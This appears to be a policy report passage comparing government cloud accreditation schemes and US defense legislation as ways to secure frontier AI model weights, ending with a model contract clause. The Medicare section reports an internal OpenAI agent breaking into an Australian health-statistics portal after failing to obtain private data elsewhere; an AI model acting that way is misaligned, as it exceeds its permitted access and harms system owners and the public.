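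The EU has tried to replace national schemes with a single one, called EUCS. EU member states have argued since 2020 over whether its top level should include ownership rules like France's. A 2024 draft left those rules out, and the scheme had still not been adopted in January 2026, when the European Commission proposed revising the law it depends on. Vendors therefore can't yet plan on a single European certificate.

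### Getting to PROTECTED in Australia

PROTECTED is the lowest of Australia's three levels of classified information, below SECRET and TOP SECRET. A vendor that wants to handle PROTECTED information hires an assessor from the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). The assessor checks the vendor's services against the Information Security Manual, a catalog of controls from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency. Under the directorate's guidance (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025), each government agency reads the assessor's report and decides for itself whether to accept the risk.

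The assessor Gaurav Vikash explains in Cybernion's *ISM June 2026 Changes* (2026) that a cloud service must have been assessed within the previous 24 months, against the edition of the Information Security Manual current at the time. A new edition doesn't cancel an existing report. But adding an AI feature to an assessed service counts as a material change, so a vendor that puts a chatbot into its document system needs a reassessment before the 24 months are up.

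US paperwork gives a vendor a head start, but according to Vikash, IRAP and FedRAMP have no reciprocity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cloud assessment and authorisation FAQ* (2025) says assessors can reuse evidence from earlier security assessments if nothing important has changed since, but should check that older evidence is still accurate.

For PROTECTED information, the company that hosts the service also needs certification from the Department of Home Affairs. Cybernion describes the certification as a check on the host's ownership, control, operations and supply chain. IRAP checks a particular system, so a vendor could pass one check and fail the other.

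### Which AI services qualify, and through whom

Large cloud companies hold the assessments that matter most for frontier models. In March, Microsoft completed new IRAP assessments of Azure, Dynamics 365 and Microsoft 365, up to the PROTECTED level (Microsoft, 2026). According to AWS, an assessor finished the latest review of its cloud in June, bringing the number of services at that level to 167. A cloud company's assessment doesn't cover everything on its platform, so an agency that wants an OpenAI model through Azure or Claude through AWS should check that the assessed list includes that model service.

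OpenAI holds its US authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise directly, but that authorization doesn't apply in Australia. OpenAI would need an IRAP assessment of its own service to offer it there for PROTECTED information.

For less sensitive work, Australian agencies can use the developers' public products. *Not sensitive?*, an analysis by the law firm Mallesons, explains that a government advisory approves public AI tools hosted by OpenAI or Anthropic, such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as tools from hosts that Home Affairs has certified. Other providers must be assessed for foreign ownership, control or influence. The two American developers therefore need neither the certification nor the assessment, but only for their public tools.

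The three largest American cloud companies have also had their platforms assessed under the national schemes of Canada, Germany and Japan. A developer can sell to those governments by supplying one of these companies, as Anthropic did to reach US classified networks, without an assessor examining the developer's laboratory.

### Whether any scheme covers the weights elsewhere

Since December 2025, Australia's manual has recommended that organizations verify the source and integrity of AI models, model weights and training data, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025). A host could meet the recommendation on weights by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file it received with one from the developer. Like a digital signature, this check guards against tampering with the weights but does not stop anyone from copying them.

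The same edition recommends limiting how fast users can query a model and hiding the exact confidence scores behind its answers. Both make it harder for someone using the service normally to train an imitation from the model's outputs, but neither protects the weights from an intruder. An earlier control, from the Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM September 2025 changes* (2025), calls for storing models in a file format that can't run hidden code, which protects the computer that loads the model.

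A newer recommendation comes closer to covering development systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) says that programs should not share credentials with other programs or across development, testing and live environments. The credential that many of OpenAI's research workloads shared in July 2026 would have gone against it. But an IRAP assessor applies the manual to the assessed service, so a developer would have to keep research credentials from opening that service but could still let its research machines share credentials with one another.

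Vendors also have a reason to keep the assessed area small. Vikash advises smaller providers that a tight boundary keeps the number of controls and the cost manageable. A frontier developer could afford a wider boundary, but the scheme doesn't reward it for drawing one.

The Canadian, German, French and Japanese schemes also assess a cloud service, so they normally don't cover a training cluster that is separate from it. France's ownership rules determine who can operate the French copy of a model, but they don't affect how the developer protects the copies it keeps in California.

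Cyber Essentials can reach further because a company can certify all its IT. UK central government requires the certificate, or proof of equivalent safeguards, for many contracts that involve personal information or certain IT services. If a developer certified the whole company, its researchers' laptops would need firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, access controls and protection from malicious software. But a developer can instead certify only a separately managed part of its network. The scheme is also meant to stop common, fairly unskilled attacks, so even company-wide certification wouldn't do much against a foreign intelligence service.

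### The UK code written for AI models

The UK government published a code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Unlike the cloud schemes, it is written for developers as well as the organizations that run their models, and it covers a model's life from design to disposal. That April, the European standards body ETSI issued a technical specification based on the code, and it later made the specification a European standard, EN 304 223.

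Several of the code's 13 principles apply directly to the places where developers keep weights. Developers should control access to their models and training pipelines, create separate environments for development and fine-tuning, and give each person only the access they need. They should also dispose of retired models securely, which would remove forgotten copies that a thief might find.

A developer that followed the code would therefore have to protect even a research cluster that had never held government data. But like FedRAMP's indicators, the code doesn't specify which attackers the protection should stop.

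The code is also voluntary. The UK has a purchasing rule for Cyber Essentials but doesn't appear to have one for the AI code or the ETSI standard. None of the other governments compared here appears to require either one across its purchases. A department could still put the standard into an individual contract, which would be easier than writing new requirements because the text already exists and applies to the developer's own systems. The department would need to add a minimum strength for each safeguard and a way to check it.

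### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent had been asked to research medical spending, and it turned to the portal after failing to get private data from another health agency. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information.

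OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12 but didn't notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. It emailed the notice to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

The breach doesn't seem to have changed Australia's purchasing rules. The September edition of the Information Security Manual added many controls on AI agents, including a register of each agent's permissions, but it was online before OpenAI sent its notice. The government's first step afterward was to order departments to review their own outdated systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026).

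On November 10 the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from an official review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalize companies that break security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty, and the government doesn't expect to introduce the legislation until 2027.

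The planned law could do more to protect model weights than any of the accreditation schemes. One of the six obligations under consideration would require AI companies to maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That wording covers training, whether or not the company sells to the government. The reporting proposal is less certain to help, because the examples it gives are misaligned behavior and cyber incidents caused by AI agents. The list is open-ended, but neither example covers a human spy copying weights from a research cluster.

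Enforcement would also be difficult against companies whose training systems are in the United States. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that the companies are so wealthy that fining them enough is almost impossible, and that their leaders should face criminal liability. The government is considering a new offense for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The offense would address incidents like the Medicare breach more directly than it would stolen weights.

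Australia could act sooner through its contracts. Neely (2026), an Australian consultant, proposes in the commentary *Make breach disclosure a condition of purchase* requiring vendors to disclose breaches as a condition of selling to government, and notes that this needs no new legislation. Australia could do this through its existing protective security rules, which, as Mallesons explains, bind a supplier when a contract, panel agreement or government direction requires it.

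A requirement to report within 72 hours of discovery, like the one for US defense contractors, would have cut the time between the breach and OpenAI's notice from 83 days to about 57, assuming OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12. Of those 57 days, 54 passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident, so a disclosure rule would need to come with a duty to monitor internal systems. The rule would also have to cover incidents unrelated to the product on sale, because the Medicare agent was not part of a service that Australia had bought.

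### Pooling buying power or dividing it

If allied governments recognized one another's assessments, a vendor could prove its security once and sell to all of them. This would help small companies most. For the security of model weights, the larger benefit would be bargaining power, since a developer would find it harder to refuse seven governments with the same requirement than to refuse one.

Recognition alone wouldn't create that requirement. If Australia and Canada accepted FedRAMP's results, they would also accept its boundary, which usually excludes training. With separate schemes, one country can at least require more than the others.

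National ownership rules tend to divide the allies' buying power, because each government wants its own host and its own conditions. They can also increase the number of copies that a developer has to worry about. Suppose five governments each require a local company to run the model, and each of the five copies has a 1% chance of theft in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one is:

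1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

A single shared copy with the same protection would have a 1% chance. These percentages are made up, and a good local host might protect the weights better than a careless shared one. But each additional host gives more administrators and machines access to them.

Governments still have good reasons to care about ownership. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos-class models. iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* reported that Australian guidance issued in August advised company boards to treat foreign ownership and control of their AI providers as a cyber risk in its own right. The guidance didn't cite the US order or any other event. Since 2024, a direction from the Department of Home Affairs has required Australian agencies to manage similar risks in their technology.

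Ownership rules give an ally only limited protection against this risk. If Washington cuts off access, a local host may be able to keep an existing copy running, but it can't produce the next version, and nearly all the leading frontier developers are in the United States. Australia's government has taken another approach for cyber defense. In May it told agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. A buyer that doesn't need a product can insist on its own terms, but it also gives the developer less reason to accept them.

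Allies could compromise by separating ownership checks from security checks, as Australia does. Each could accept the others' security assessments and still decide for itself which owners to trust. Allies could also agree on a shared requirement for developers' own systems, which no country's ownership rules would prevent. The ETSI standard is a possible starting point.

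## Writing contract requirements that reach the weights

No existing scheme requires a developer to protect its weights wherever it keeps them. In December 2025, Congress gave the Defense Department much of the job of writing such a requirement, in Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The department hasn't announced a finished rule, and under the law's wording the rule could be weak in several ways.

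### What Section 1513 requires

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The department must then amend DFARS, its procurement rules, "or take other similar action" so that contractors have to follow those standards.

The law covers an AI system and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". It names source code, model weights, training data, the methods and algorithms used to build the system, and the software used to test whether it is trustworthy. This is much broader than the customer data that FedRAMP protects or the controlled information that CMMC protects.

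The duties apply to any company with a "contract or other agreement" under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts a covered system. The words "other agreement" matter because the department bought from OpenAI and Anthropic through other transaction agreements, to which the standard clauses don't automatically apply.

Security must be proportional to the risk to national security or foreign policy if someone stole or tampered with the system. The most capable systems come first, and the strictest tier must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems. That phrase covers a wide range of protection. DISA allows unclassified national security systems at IL5 and secret ones at IL6, which correspond roughly to parts of RAND's SL3 and SL4. Applying even IL5 to a training cluster would be a big change for most developers, but neither level would reliably stop a state's highest-priority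 operation.

The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this balancing test with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, which includes the line "speed wins." In June a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to revise its buying processes so that it could adopt the newest models quickly. The department's leaders may therefore give a lot of weight to avoiding delay. But according to a Lawfare article, cybersecurity is one part of AI safety on which the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree.

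### Where the wording is weak

The biggest uncertainty is what it means for the department to have "acquired" an AI system, because frontier developers mostly sell access to a model and the customer never owns the weights.

| Arrangement | Does Section 1513 cover the developer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer builds a model for the department | Yes | It develops the system under a contract |
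| The developer runs its commercial model for the department | Probably | It hosts the system under an agreement, but could argue that the department acquired only a service |
| The developer gives the weights to a cloud company, which sells the service | Probably not | It has no agreement with the department |
| The developer holds a stronger model that it hasn't sold | Probably not | The department hasn't acquired that model |

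The argument that services don't count is fairly weak, because the procurement regulations define acquisition to include them. The resale gap is more serious, because a developer could avoid the new duties by supplying its model through another company, as Anthropic first did.

Even a covered developer could dispute which copies of the weights it has to protect. Every copy contains the same numbers, so a definition that includes the model's "numerical parameters" arguably covers them all. But the framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the department "from the use of such technologies", and the requirements must be narrowly tailored. A developer could argue that a theft from its commercial servers is unrelated to the department's use. The better reading covers every copy, since security has to match the risk of theft and a thief can take any copy. The department could settle the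 question with one sentence in its regulation.

The only insider threats the law lists are also those from the Defense Department's own workforce. The list isn't exhaustive, so the framework can cover a developer's employees, but the law should have named them because they are the insiders most likely to be able to copy the weights.

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. By contrast, Section 1512, which covers the department's own use of AI, gave officials 180 days to develop and implement a policy, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. Section 1513 requires the framework to include a timetable, so the department sets its own schedule when it finishes the document.

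The only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the department was due to give the congressional defense committees a status update. The law doesn't require it to publish the update. Basumallik and colleagues, writing in July, listed the deadline but didn't report whether the department had met it. Developers that want to prepare for the rules therefore have little information to work from.

Finally, the department must build the framework as an extension of its existing schemes, including CMMC, "to the maximum extent feasible". Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's alert from January, took this to mean that the AI standards would become part of CMMC. Six months later the department suspended the phase of CMMC that relies on outside assessors. If the AI rules copy the part still in force, most developers will assess their own compliance. CMMC's scope test would also exclude a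 typical training cluster unless the department rewrote the test.

The department could use DISA's cloud security guide alongside CMMC. The guide is also a department framework, and it already includes staff vetting, physical separation and a government approval step. Lawfare reported that another section of the same act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign states. That guidance could supply the technical standard.

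### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in October 2026, would give the department more information about how developers protect their weights. The department would have 180 days to issue the rules. According to Vincent, companies with AI deals of $100 million or more would have to disclose who can access their weights, describe their security practices, report thefts within 72 hours, and report a material flaw or worrying model behavior within seven days. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

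Unlike FedRAMP's incident rule, the bill's rule could cover a theft from a research cluster that has never held a government file. But the bill's security guidance is voluntary, so a company could comply even if 2,000 employees can copy its best model, as long as it reports that number truthfully and certifies it every 90 days.

The disclosures could also help a spy, who could use a list of everyone able to copy the weights to choose people to bribe or threaten. Sending an updated list to the government also creates another copy to steal. The department could instead ask for job titles and headcounts, and inspect the names at the company's offices.

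Gillibrand's own earlier bill, S. 4656, has better wording on who is covered. The text that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published in June applies to agreements for the "hosting, integration, or provision" of a model for the department's use, which avoids the argument over "acquired". Its definition of a reportable incident covers unauthorized access to weights as well as theft, including some cases in which a model acts autonomously. According to the bill-summary service PolicyRisk, each report would have to state whether anyone had accessed or altered the weights. PolicyRisk listed no cosponsors for S. 4656, but Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) reported that Gillibrand planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defense bill.

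### The FY2027 defense bill

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 is the most likely place for Congress to fix Section 1513, because Congress passes such an act every year. The House approved its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported. The next day, senators withdrew a motion to take up theirs, according to BillTrack50 (2026). By October the two chambers were trying to reconcile the texts. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) describes lawmakers still fighting over parts of the bill on November 12.

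Several provisions touch on AI security:

- The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would have the department write security standards for AI agents, and would pay grants to help small and nontraditional contractors get certified at CMMC Level 2.
- The Senate version would also make contractors that use AI submit a machine-readable AI bill of materials before an award and update it within 48 hours, according to PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.
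- House subcommittee text from the House Armed Services Committee included a framework for deploying new models rapidly and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.
- Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered guidance on insider threats at AI contractors, including in their "development infrastructure".

Jackson's proposal comes closest to protecting a training cluster, but *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) states that no contractor would have to adopt any safeguard in the guidance. Like Banks and Gillibrand, Jackson would have the government advise on the developer's laboratory without imposing a duty there. None of the listed provisions would require a developer to protect its weights to a set standard.

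### Whether a contract can reach how a company builds a model

The government already uses purchasing to influence AI development for a purpose other than security. President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles, "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. The second bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must let the government charge a vendor for removing a model if the vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem.

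This is a useful precedent, since training happens mostly before the sale and on the developer's own machines. It also shows the limits of such terms, because a developer can adjust the version it sells to the government and leave its other models as they are. An agency can check truthfulness by asking the model questions, but no answer will show whether someone has copied the weights, so a security clause has to require inspection of the developer's systems. The truth-seeking rules mostly avoid such inspection, and the order told officials to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose weights or other sensitive technical details.

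Congress is considering an even more intrusive condition for defense contractors generally. According to PolicyRisk, the Senate's FY2027 bill would bar procurement awards after June 15, 2027 to companies that buy back their stock or pay dividends, unless they adopt an approved plan to invest in defense production. That condition would govern the finances of the whole company, including profits from private customers, so it would reach further than a requirement that a company guard the product it sells.

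### A model clause

The following clause is a starting point for a contract with a frontier developer, and a lawyer would need to add definitions.

1. **Asset.** The contractor will protect the weights of every model it supplies, the base model behind it, and any other model it holds that is at least as capable. This includes checkpoints, compressed versions and any part that would reproduce much of the model's ability. It excludes weights that the contractor has published.
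2. **Places.** The duty applies wherever the contractor, or a company working for it, keeps those weights. This includes training clusters, research machines, backups and servers for other customers. A contractor that resells another company's model will first get the developer's written agreement to these terms.
3. **Attacker.** Within 12 months, protection must be able to stop ten experienced professionals working for several months, or a dishonest employee. Within 36 months, it must be able to stop 100 specialists working for a year with a state's support. Both tests assume that the attacker has the best AI models available at the time.
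4. **Minimum measures.** Within 12 months, no more than 20 people may be able to copy the weights, and two people must approve each copy. Within 36 months, hardware must limit the data leaving any system that doesn't serve outside users to 5% of the weights' size per year.
5. **Verification.** An assessor chosen by the government will inspect these places every year and try to reach the weights. A senior officer will certify compliance every 90 days.
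6. **Reporting.** The contractor will report a theft or suspected theft from any of these places within 72 hours of discovering it.
7. **Failure.** The contractor has 90 days to fix a shortcoming. After that, the government may withhold 10% of payments and place no new orders. After 180 days, it may end the agreement and charge the contractor for the cost of moving to another supplier. A theft that the contractor reports on time is not in itself a breach.
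8. **Cost.** The contractor pays for the 12-month measures. The government pays for the assessor and an agreed share of the 36-month measures, as a separately priced item.

The department could negotiate these terms into its next prototype agreement. For wider use, Section 1513's phrase "other similar action" might allow a quick change to the buying rules while formal rulemaking continues. The department's "any lawful use" term shows that it can standardize wording when its leaders care about it. Civilian agencies could borrow the text too. In the FY2026 act, Congress required the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to develop model AI contract terms, which are optional but likely to influence contracting, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

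### Reasons for the choices

The clause covers weights but leaves out the methods and training data that Section 1513 also covers. Weights are large files stored in places that a developer can list, so an assessor can check how well the developer protects them. Research insights are much harder to contain, and a dispute over how to divide research teams could cause the negotiation to fail.

Covering models the government hasn't bought is the most contestable choice. Without this coverage, a developer could sell the government last year's model under strict rules and keep a better one on a poorly guarded cluster. Developers will object that a customer shouldn't regulate products it didn't buy, and they will disagree about which models are "at least as capable". If the government had to give something up in negotiation, it could limit the duty to supplied models and their base models, which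 would still cover the training cluster that holds those weights.

Naming an attacker prevents a developer from meeting the clause with weak versions of the right controls. The two attackers come from RAND's SL3 and SL4. Many developers are probably around SL2 now, so reaching SL3 within a year is demanding but plausible. The clause doesn't require SL5, which is not yet achievable. It also omits RAND's attacker budgets, which are out of date now that AI has made hacking cheaper.

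Naming an attacker in the contract isn't enough, because nobody can prove that a system would stop 100 specialists. The minimum measures give both sides something definite to check, since an assessor can count the people who have access and measure a network link. A developer could still meet these measures and be vulnerable in other ways.

The government chooses the assessor to avoid the conflict of interest that arises when the vendor hires one. The assessor's report would describe the developer's weak points in detail, so only a few cleared officials should be able to read it.

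The penalties increase gradually because officials would rarely use immediate termination. They are reluctant to cut off a supplier they need, as FedRAMP's approval of GCC High showed, and are more likely to withhold a payment. Automatic termination after a reported theft would also give a developer's managers a strong reason not to look too closely for thefts.

The cost has to be shared because the contracts are so small. RAND's SL4 includes a security team of about 100 people. At an assumed $400,000 each, the team costs $40 million a year:

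| Compared with | Amount per year | The team's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate | $40 billion | 0.1% |
| The ceiling of its 2025 defense award | $100 million | 40% |
| The value in HigherGov's record of that award | $1 million | 4,000% |

OpenAI could easily afford the team, but it would be foolish to hire one just to keep a contract worth $1 million a year. The developer should pay for the earlier measures because they protect its own property from criminals and rivals. Stopping a foreign state mostly benefits the public, so it is reasonable for the public to pay part of the cost. The Senate's proposed CMMC grants are based on similar reasoning but are smaller, at up to $100,000 per company from a $50 million fund, which is enough for 500 full grants.

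### Objections to using contracts

**Vendors may turn down contracts over a weight security clause.** The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) warned that the proposed limits on buybacks and dividends could force companies out of defense work. Business groups could make the same argument about a weight security clause, and Anthropic has already refused one defense contract term.

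A disagreement over weight security would be more about cost and intrusion than principle. Cost sharing addresses the expense, and tight control of the assessor's report helps limit the intrusion. Proposing the clause to every developer at once would also help, since no company would bear the expense alone.

**A stronger objection is that few bidders may remain.** A company that owns its data centers can change its hardware more easily than one that rents from several cloud providers, so strict rules would favor the largest firms. The department was able to replace Claude within months because it had other suppliers, and a clause that left only two qualified bidders would weaken its position in the next dispute.

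The 36-month deadline gives smaller developers some time to comply. A senior official could also grant a waiver, but each waiver should expire after a year, and the official should explain it to Congress. Otherwise officials could keep waiving the clause for every supplier they depend on.

**Progress may slow.** Researchers do work more slowly when they can't copy a model to the machine they want. Section 1513 requires the department to weigh this cost, and a rough calculation shows how it might. Suppose better security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 5%, and that a theft would cost the United States six months of its lead over a rival. The security then saves, on average:

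(0.20 − 0.05) × 6 months = 0.9 months of lead a year

On these made-up figures, the measures are worthwhile if they delay research by less than about 27 days a year. The result depends heavily on the chance of theft, which nobody knows well. It also counts only the lost lead, so a longer delay would be justified if a thief could use the model for cyberattacks or weapons work.

**A buyer can't bind companies that don't sell to it.** This gap is already large. The department has excluded Anthropic, so even a well-written defense clause wouldn't cover the weights of a leading frontier developer. A company could also decide that private customers are enough.

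Other federal policy doesn't fill the gap yet. According to the consulting firm ML Strategies, a 2026 executive order set up voluntary government access to powerful models before release and states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing of AI development. A House bill published in July by Representative Trahan's office (2026) would go further by treating unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", whether or not the developer is a government supplier. Cybersecurity Dive describes House legislation that would have GAO audit the security measures protecting model weights.

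A law that covers every frontier developer would protect weights better than any contract clause. But it could take years to pass, and the department can change its next agreement without waiting for it. If a few developers have worked under the clause by then, Congress will know what the measures cost and which ones an assessor can check.
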